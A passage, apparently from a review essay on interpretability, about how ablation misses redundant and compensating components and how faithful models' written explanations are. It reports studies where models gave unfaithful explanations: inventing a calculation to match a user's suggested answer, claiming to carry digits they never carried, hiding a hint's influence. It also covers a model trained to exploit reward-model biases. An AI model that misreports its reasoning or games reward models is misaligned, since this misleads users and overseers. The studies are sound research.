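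*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that the claim that one cause preempted another needs its own evidence. In its example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the "but-for" test, something is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome. If Julie could have given Bob nothing, only she counts as a cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, neither woman counts, because the two halves would have killed Bob anyway. Under a more elaborate definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, only Julie is a cause in the first case, but both women are in the second. Dyrkolbotn finds it odd that Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done instead. Ablation has the same problem, since a component's measured effect depends on the replacement value. Dyrkolbotn proposes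 presuming that a possible cause contributed unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it.

This evidence is easy to get in a neural network because researchers can read each component's output. B's output was zero, so A preempted it. In Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical parallel circuits, nothing suggests that either blocked the other, so we should presume that both contributed. An explanation that names only one leaves out an actual cause.

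GPT-2 small falls between these cases. Gong and colleagues measured how much its attention heads write towards "Mary" rather than "John", with and without the three name movers:

| | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute to it. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the normal run, so the name movers only partly preempted them. An explanation that omits the backups leaves out both this small contribution and the large one they could make if the name movers were removed.

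### Explaining this answer and predicting an intervention

A backup that wrote nothing is not part of the reason the model answered "Mary" on this occasion. Dyrkolbotn separates claims about a particular event, such as that smoking caused Bill's cancer, from general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. An explanation of one answer is a claim about a particular event. Listing B beside A could mislead readers into thinking that B had helped.

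But people also use explanations to decide what to change. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by only 0.28, yet an engineer who reads that they contribute 2.52 may expect removing them to eliminate nearly all of it. An edit meant to stop the model from giving the answer would then fail, even though the explanation was true of the normal run.

Gong and colleagues think a causal explanation should serve this second use too. They conclude that explaining a model with self-repair means describing both which circuit is normally active and how the work shifts when that circuit breaks down.

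The two positions are compatible as long as everyone distinguishes what contributed most to an answer from what the answer depended on. "Head 9.9 contributed most" doesn't imply anything about what the model would do without head 9.9. "The model answered 'Mary' because of head 9.9" is riskier, since many readers will infer that the answer would otherwise have been different. A researcher can easily prevent this inference by ablating the named pathway once and reporting whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, readers learn that the model can compensate, even if the researcher hasn't done the much harder work of finding out which components do so. Identifying those components is necessary for predicting what happens when someone removes several pathways at once.

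### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller argues that leaving out redundant causes is a problem even for researchers who don't plan to edit the model. Suppose two neurons feed a third that is near its ceiling, so that either alone raises it almost as far as both together. The third neuron then behaves much like an OR gate, and a search that removes one component at a time will probably discard both of the neurons that feed it.

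Mueller argues that the causes ablation studies miss are not a random sample, because models may encode some kinds of phenomena redundantly more often than others. If, for example, a model tracked grammatical agreement through several parallel routes but stored each rare fact only once, ablation studies would find the facts and overlook much of the grammar. Some omissions are unavoidable, because nobody can test every combination of components in a large model, and one might do little harm. But the same omission across hundreds of studies would distort our picture of how models work.

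The argument counts against the strongest-pathway standard mainly when researchers rank pathways by ablation, because having a backup can lower a pathway's rank by ablation but not by direct effect.

Another reply is that causation in a neural network comes in degrees, so a partly redundant component still shows a small effect. Mueller accepts this but points out that researchers usually apply a threshold, keep the components above it and treat the rest as if they weren't causes. The standard is an extreme case of this, since it keeps only one pathway.

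As remedies, he recommends searching over sets of components and using more varied data. He also suggests intervening in both directions, much as noising and denoising do. In the example of the neuron near its ceiling, this would reveal both inputs.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. Effects in these models are often additive, so each component still makes a measurable difference and a search can find it.

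Later work has weakened this caveat only slightly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found OR gates that look like overdetermination, but they found them in GPT-2 small, which is not a large model. Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons in models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, but these are closer to the opposite of overdetermination, because changing either group alone was enough to flip the answer. If the answer had been overdetermined, changing only one group would have left it the same.

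### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

A preempted cause is easier to find than an overdetermining one, because the researcher knows what to remove first. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate every other component $u$ by itself and record the change in the logits, $\delta z_u$.
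3. Ablate $S$, then ablate $u$ as well, and record the further change, $\delta z_{u|S}$.
4. Score $u$ by how much the size of its effect has grown:

$$\mathrm{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the average over the prompts of the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. The method therefore doesn't require the right answer. It takes about two runs per component for each prompt.

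The three-pathway example shows why the subtraction matters. Here A is the primary set, and the size of an effect is the drop in the total. Ablating B doesn't change the total while A works but lowers it by 1.8 once A is gone, so B scores 1.8. Ablating C lowers the total by 1.0 either way, so C scores 0 although it is important.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to scores taken from the normal model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set works and 0 after its removal. Take a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$, both with an activation of 1, and suppose the logits are

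$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is the part of the logits that favours the answer. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ does. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient for $b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the normal model must therefore rate $b$ and $n$ equally. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, so $b$ supplies all of $w$ and $n$ still supplies nothing.

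The proof covers only those three facts about a component, and only a backup that is perfectly dormant. Other evidence from the normal model can identify backups much better. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues could identify the backups quite well by looking for heads whose output sizes varied together with those of the name movers. Looking for heads that attend from the last token to the right name worked even better, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

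They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking of heads in GPT-2 small | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best importance score from the normal model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers, no subtraction | 0.758 |
| Outputs that vary with the name movers' outputs | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
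| Attention to the right name | 0.96 |

To check that the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to damage, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and how much they changed the output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

The figure of 0.941 is less impressive than it looks for someone who wants a short list. Only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top 20. The test also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of five dormant heads from measurements on the normal model alone, and the method found these with an AUC of 0.983. (Three of the five were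 on the original list too.)

To test whether the top eight heads do the repairing, the researchers also removed the name movers and then froze those eight heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze random heads instead.

Incompleteness here is the gap between how much the circuit loses and how much the full model loses when the name movers are removed. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. This tests only one case of Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones, since adding the top eight from the ranking without subtraction reduced it further, to 0.18, though only one of them was a known backup.

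The researchers tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using induction heads as the primary set. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but they beat the model's next induction heads, a more demanding comparison, in only five. In twelve further tests with four types of head, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of just 0.12 with how much repair each head did. The method can find backups that normal importance scores miss, but it isn't yet a reliable guide to how much each one matters.

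### Compensation as a constant response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, disputes the idea that compensating components respond only when part of the model is damaged. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components already respond to the signal in the normal model, mostly by counteracting it, and that an ablation only reduces this opposition. A single ablation can't show which view is right because it compares only two states, with and without the signal, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength in steps.

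They used the pairs of true and false statements from their study of verdict neurons. If $a$ is a core neuron's activation on one statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement and $m$ the average of the two, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a').$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value from the partner statement. At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of a later unit $r$, such as another neuron. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core neuron to match, and recorded how much of the margin was lost. Their law says that this contribution changes in a straight line:

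$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution changes with that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For example, neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has an $\mathrm{own}$ of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It contributes −0.79 to the margin in the normal run, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and roughly 0 when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal therefore recovers 0.40 of the margin, although no component has switched on.

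An ordinary ablation that sets the neuron to some value $v$ is then a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'},$$

which the researcher usually doesn't know. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but when $a$ and $a'$ are close together the dose can be very large, and it reached 5.1 in size in this data. A value from another prompt may leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it. This could explain some of the variation that earlier studies found in self-repair.

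Of the 81 later units tested in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units that raise or lower words such as "true" and "wrong". They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

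The evidence supports a smooth response more strongly than a straight line. By a standard measure of misfit, a quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses about six times better than a line did. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten and the law no longer applies.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapping the two names to make the partner sentence. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Two others, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The last, 11.10, followed a curve that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7.

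This result depends heavily on the normal run. When the researchers refitted the lines without it, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, while an earlier head that the intervention couldn't have affected did pass. They acknowledge that their law doesn't describe components that are inactive in the normal model and become active only after an ablation, and that they haven't ruled out such components.

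### A dormant spare or an active opponent

An explanation can omit compensators without leaving out anything that affected the answer only if they are dormant. If they actively oppose the answer, they do affect it, sometimes a lot. In the normal run of Qwen2.5-7B, one later neuron contributed −5.7 to a total margin of 18.76, or −30%, compared with 35% for the strongest core neuron by the same measure. The most prominent counterweights in Gemma, Mistral and Llama contributed about −22%, −13% and −1%, respectively.

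An explanation that names the core neuron would still meet the strongest-pathway standard, which considers only contributions towards the answer. But its author could no longer justify leaving out the rest of the model by saying that it did nothing. Opposition can also make the answer depend less on the strongest pathway than that pathway's output suggests, because the pathway can provoke a response that cancels much of what it wrote. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who survives a rolling boulder by ducking. She ducks because of the boulder, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

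The difference also matters for edits, because removing a dormant backup by itself changes nothing, while removing a component that suppresses the answer makes that answer stronger. Someone who mistook a suppressing component for a backup and deleted it to make a later edit more effective would make the unwanted answer more likely until the later edit was made.

A component with a negative slope isn't necessarily an opponent. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 contributed 0.07 towards "Mary" in the normal run and 0.21 after they removed the name movers. If its contribution changed linearly, the slope would be −0.14, which makes the head a counterweight by definition even though it always helped. Ahmad and colleagues found no response in this head, possibly because they left the third name mover working and measured total rather than direct effects. Ablating a known backup in the normal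 model lowers the margin by about 0.05 on average. Most backups, at least in GPT-2 small, therefore seem to be weak helpers, which fits neither description well.

Opposing heads matter there too. Removing the name movers raises the contribution of the eight backups by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Part of the second increase must come from weaker opposition by heads 10.7 and 11.10.

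The two papers partly disagree because their methods favour different components. Conditional co-ablation gives higher scores to components whose effect grows after the removal. A component that works against the answer can help restore it by opposing it less, but its effect then shrinks, so it will tend to score below zero and drop out of the list, however much it helps. Ahmad and colleagues' method detects both kinds of change but labels them the same.

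### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

A backup that switches on should do nothing until the primary signal falls below some level, and only then start to contribute. A component with a constant slope should respond to even a slight reduction. Gong and colleagues came close to testing this when they weakened the three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell if they then ablated a backup. The table compares this with what B writes when A is weakened in the same way:

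| Primary signal removed | Average effect of ablating a backup in GPT-2 small | B in the three-pathway example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.062 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.076 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 1.8 |

The backups' effect grows in almost equal steps from the start, which suggests a constant response but doesn't prove it. B is a switch, but its values also rise evenly after a smaller first step, because it switches on when A has lost only 10% of its output. The figures for GPT-2 small are also averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could still look like a straight line if each head switched on at a different point.

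A better experiment would change the primary signal in much smaller steps around its normal strength and record each compensator separately on each prompt. It should use the same primary set and the same measure of contribution for every component, and hold normalisation fixed. It should also make the signal slightly stronger than normal, which neither paper did. The possible results would be easy to tell apart:

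| Type of component | Normal signal | Slightly stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant spare | contributes nothing | still contributes nothing |
| Active opponent | works against the answer | works against it more |
| Weak helper with a negative slope | supports the answer | supports it less |

Ahmad and colleagues say that any compensator that has almost no response in the normal model and becomes active only after an ablation would refute their account. One clear case would show that dormant backups exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on many components and tasks, and the results may well differ between heads of the same model.

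## What the standard asks of reasoning that a model writes

A model's written reason rarely mentions attention heads or neurons, so applying the strongest-pathway standard to it means showing first that the text describes a mechanism inside the model, and then that this mechanism contributed more to the answer than any other. A reason can fail the first test by describing a calculation that never took place, or the second by correctly describing a pathway that contributed little.

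It also matters whether the model writes the text before or after its answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer and can read them as it produces the rest, so the text may itself be part of a pathway. An explanation written after the answer can't have contributed to it and can only describe what happened earlier. Researchers who study written reasoning don't discuss the standard by name, so any account of how it applies to their cases is a reconstruction.

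### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used pruned attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". They found two pathways working in parallel:

- **Rough size:** a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
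- **Last digit:** a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95. The researchers then asked the model for 36+59 in one word and, after it answered, asked how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't report its own method, and suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

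The reply is hard to match to a mechanism. Adding 6 and 9 resembles the last-digit pathway, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. A lenient reader could call the reply a garbled description of that pathway, while a strict reader would say it describes schoolbook addition, which the model didn't do. The standard doesn't specify how close the match has to be. The match also depends on how researchers describe the mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes addition in three mid-sized models as an operation on numbers arranged along a helix, which resembles neither carrying nor a pair of lookup tables.

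Even a perfect description of one pathway might not be of the strongest one, because Lindsey and colleagues don't rank the two. The ranking probably depends on which wrong answer is chosen for comparison. Both 94 and 95 are near 92, so the last-digit pathway must be the reason the model wrote 95 rather than 94. The rough-size pathway must be the reason it didn't write 45, which also ends in 5. An explanation that named only one pathway could meet the standard for one comparison and fail it for the other.

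The graphs are also incomplete. They describe a substitute for the model, and the researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So the evidence counts against the carrying explanation, but the graph may have missed a carrying step.

### An invented calculation and a weak bias

A second case from the same research is easier to judge because it doesn't require comparing contributions. The model was asked to compute cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by working backwards from the user's 4, dividing it by 5. When the researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the written steps consistently ended at the new number. Written steps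 that present 0.8 as a calculated cosine describe a mechanism that isn't in the graph, so they fail the standard.

The standard gives a less comfortable result for a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Several other pathways, through features active in ordinary recipes, contributed more. But steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

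If one of those recipe pathways was the strongest, the standard would accept a reason that mentioned only a habit of putting chocolate in recipes. It would reject a reason that mentioned only the reward models' biases, although someone auditing the model would most want to know about those. (Steering pushes features below zero instead of just switching them off, so the experiment doesn't prove that the answer would have changed without them.)

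### Several sources for one written step

Parallel pathways also occur while a model writes a chain of thought. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied this in Llama-2 7B, an old and small model by current standards. Their problems involved invented creatures so that the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. In a typical problem, every lempus is a tumpus, every tumpus is bright, and Max is a lempus. To decide whether Max is bright, the model writes a chain of short sentences from "Max is a lempus" to "Max is bright".

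The researchers split such chains into ten subtasks, in which the model decides what to write next, copies a statement or draws an inference. They looked for all the attention heads that write the answer, and they did this without switching any heads off, because a backup might then have taken over. Several heads wrote the answer at the same time, all in the later half of the model. They collected it from the solved examples in the prompt, from the question and from the steps the model had already written. The model used its own steps more in some subtasks than in others.

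A claim that the model answered because of its written steps would therefore meet the standard only for subtasks where the route through those steps contributed most. For another subtask in the same chain, the strongest route might start directly from the question.

### Mentioning influential words more often

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) argue that a faithful explanation should mention influential factors more often than weak ones. This is the standard's closest counterpart for written text. Other researchers had earlier tested explanations by inserting a word into the input and, if the model's answer changed, checking whether its new explanation included the word. A model could get a perfect score on that test by repeating the whole input in every explanation.

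Siegel and colleagues instead measure how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the insertion, the influence of insertion $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

Let $M_i$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)(M_i - \bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}}.$$

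Suppose four inserted words have influences of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two, the score is 0.99. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.16. If they mention all four, the score is 0, because the mentions don't vary with influence.

In one of their examples, a text says that four horses are pulling a carriage, and the model must judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation said that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2 with random adjectives and adverbs on three kinds of question. These are the results for the largest model when it answered before explaining:

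| Type of question | Influential words left out (earlier test) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the five-option questions did best on the earlier test and worst on the new one. They were long and repeated much of the input, so they included most of the inserted words whether or not those words had influenced the answer.

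However, the shift of 0.7 is the total effect of "joyous" through every pathway that responds to it, not the influence of a single pathway. One pathway might compare its meaning with "scrawny", while another might react to any cheerful word. The measure can't show which contributed more, and if two strong pathways pushed in opposite directions, the word could have no measured influence. A pathway that didn't respond to the inserted word, such as a general preference for one answer, wouldn't affect the score. To decide whether the explanation about joyous horses meets the standard, a researcher would still have to measure the pathways for that answer.

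### All the important causes or only some

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a higher bar than naming the largest contributor. They require a faithful chain of thought to identify "all causally important factors" and describe correctly how these relate to one another. They divide this into four requirements:

1. **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
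2. **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the written reasoning instead of from something else that the text leaves out.
3. **Completeness:** the text includes every critical cause. (The completeness of a circuit is a different property, which concerns its behaviour after removals.)
4. **Soundness:** the reasoning follows appropriate rules, such as those of logic.

The fourth condition fits badly with the others. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they also say all four are jointly necessary. An accurate account of faulty reasoning would fail this condition but would meet the strongest-pathway standard, which doesn't require the reasoning to be correct.

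They class the addition case as a failure of completeness, because the model's reply left out the lookup tables. They describe such failures as lossy rather than false. That seems too mild here, because if the model never carried a 1, the reply was false as well as incomplete. The model also gave its answer before explaining it, so the answer can't have depended on the explanation.

According to a classification by GPT-4o, 21.7% of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought treated the written steps as an account of the model's reasoning and based a central claim or a safety argument on them.

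Much of the evidence for unfaithful reasoning comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add a suggested answer to the prompt, select the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

A hint can change an answer without being the strongest pathway. Suppose one pathway contributes 1.5 towards "yes" and another 2.0 towards "no", so the model answers "no" by 0.5. A hint then adds 1.0 towards "yes" through a third pathway, and the model answers "yes" by 0.5. The strongest pathway behind "yes" is still the first. An explanation that describes this pathway and omits the hint would meet the standard, although the model would have answered "no" without the hint. Barez and colleagues would presumably reject the explanation because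 it leaves out a critical cause.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, take a position between these two. They argue that a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so a missing hint may mean that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is unfaithful. They gave three small models questions with hints of three kinds, namely a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When the model switched to the suggested answer, its chain of thought omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. The researchers then applied two other tests to these cases:

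- **Filler:** they replaced the chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had contributed something.
- **Unlearning:** they trained the model to forget one written step at a time and checked whether its answer without a chain of thought changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that mattered.

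The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. A pass therefore shows that the model relies on the knowledge in a step, but not that it needed to write the step down. Neither test compares the size of different contributions, so a chain of thought could pass both because of a minor pathway.

If omissions come from compression, the hint should turn up when the model gets more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled up to 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that led to the suggested answer mention it, this chance is

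$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion and $k = 16$, it reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. More attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint, so compression is a poor explanation in those cases.

Even the figure of 0.9 is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 0.9 in 16 attempts if every question had the same rate. A user normally sees one chain, and any other chain that mentions the hint belongs to a different run. The strongest-pathway standard likewise requires an explanation to fit the run that produced the answer.

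The distinction is useful because a chain of thought that omits the hint could still name the strongest pathway, as in the invented example. But calling the text merely incomplete doesn't show that it names the strongest pathway, or that it describes any real one.

### Information that passes through the written steps

A hint can also influence the answer by changing what the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava found that chains that never mention a hint can still transmit part of its effect. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make this kind of transmission the test of faithfulness. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. Faithful reasoning should lead from $P$ through $C$ to $A$, and not directly from $P$ to $A$. They derive three conditions:

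- **Sufficiency:** the uncertainty about the answer given the chain, $H(A \mid C)$, is low.
- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

One of their measures comes close to a strongest-pathway test with two candidates, the prompt and the chain. Let $g_t$ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token $t$, i.e. how sensitive the answer is to a small change in that token. The two shares are

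$$\frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

A larger share for the chain suggests that the answer depends more on the written steps. But the prompt's share isn't only a direct effect, because the model also reads the prompt while it processes the chain. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, and their size doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the answer. A longer chain can also get a larger share because it has more tokens to add up.

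The researchers checked their measures on difficult science questions with hints, using only cases in which the hint changed the answer. They had four language models judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The chains did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. Another measure, based on comparing the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the chain, gave the opposite ranking. With only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time. The check also relies on whether the text mentions a hint, a criterion that Zaman and Srivastava consider misleading.

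Written reasoning can carry information to the answer without accurately describing how the model computed it. In the cosine case, the answer 4 may well have depended on the written 0.8, because the model went on to multiply it by 5. The chain could then do well on all three conditions while misrepresenting where 0.8 came from. The strongest-pathway standard would reject the explanation because the graph contains no evidence of the calculation it describes. The standard could accept a claim only that the answer came mostly through the written steps, since that claim is about two broad pathways.

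### Predicting related answers

The predictive test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses another language model as the observer. If the observer predicts the model's answers to related questions with accuracy $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

An increase from 80% to 84%, for example, gives a score of 20%. The experiment tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in most pairs came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. Averaged over five observers, the scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped the observers less, even when those models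 were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about its decision that other models don't have.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

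GPT-5.2's first explanation might still meet the standard. A pathway that favours inaction could have been the largest contributor, while a smaller one that responds to gender decided the answer, as the hint did in the invented example. An explanation could also meet the standard without helping anyone predict anything, if it named a component that contributes equally to every answer, like Yavuz's neuron 692. The predictive test is therefore the better guide to what a model will do next.

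### Evidence that an explanation draws on the original computation

An explanation could name the strongest pathway by luck. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines whether a model that explains an answer it has already given reuses the computation behind that answer or makes up a story that fits. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded a certain wrong option was correct. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

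An explanation that omits the expert might still draw on the same internal signal, so Eftekharizadeh intervened inside the models. The proposed evidence standard compares every promising result with a control that goes through the same procedure but doesn't carry the identity of the supposed cause. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ that of the control, the evidence for the claim is only the excess,

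$$\Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

Three kinds of evidence looked promising until the controls were in place:

| Evidence | Real intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the expert's effect on the explanation | the top components had 1.85 times the effect of random ones | the rule required at least 2 times |
| Activations from the answering run change the explanation | a shift of 0.194 | a shift of 0.189 when the expert had named another option |
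| A direction in the activations encodes the expert's choice | a small but reliable effect in Llama-3.2-3B | a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61% to 76% of that effect |

In the last case, the direction predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly, and its effect clearly exceeded that of a random direction with similar geometry. Only the comparison with scrambled labels showed how little of the effect was specific to the expert's choice. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one measure, but there the real intervention changed the activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other.

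Eftekharizadeh takes a failed test to show only that the claim is "not established", because the model could reuse the signal in a way the interventions missed. A pass isn't conclusive either, because the experiment changed which option the expert named while the answer stayed fixed, and so also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer.

Whether an explanation meets the strongest-pathway standard depends on what it says, not on how the model came to write it. If the expert's opinion was the strongest pathway behind an answer, an explanation that cited only the content of the question would fail, even if the model had internally reused the expert signal to write it. The explanation "because an expert said so" would pass, even if the model wrote this after every answer.

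The same kind of control could test whether a model's explanations track its strongest pathway. A researcher could collect pairs of prompts that have the same answer but different strongest pathways, and check whether the explanations differ accordingly. The control pairs would differ as much in wording but share a strongest pathway. If the explanations differed just as much in these pairs, the researcher would have no evidence that they track the pathway rather than the wording.
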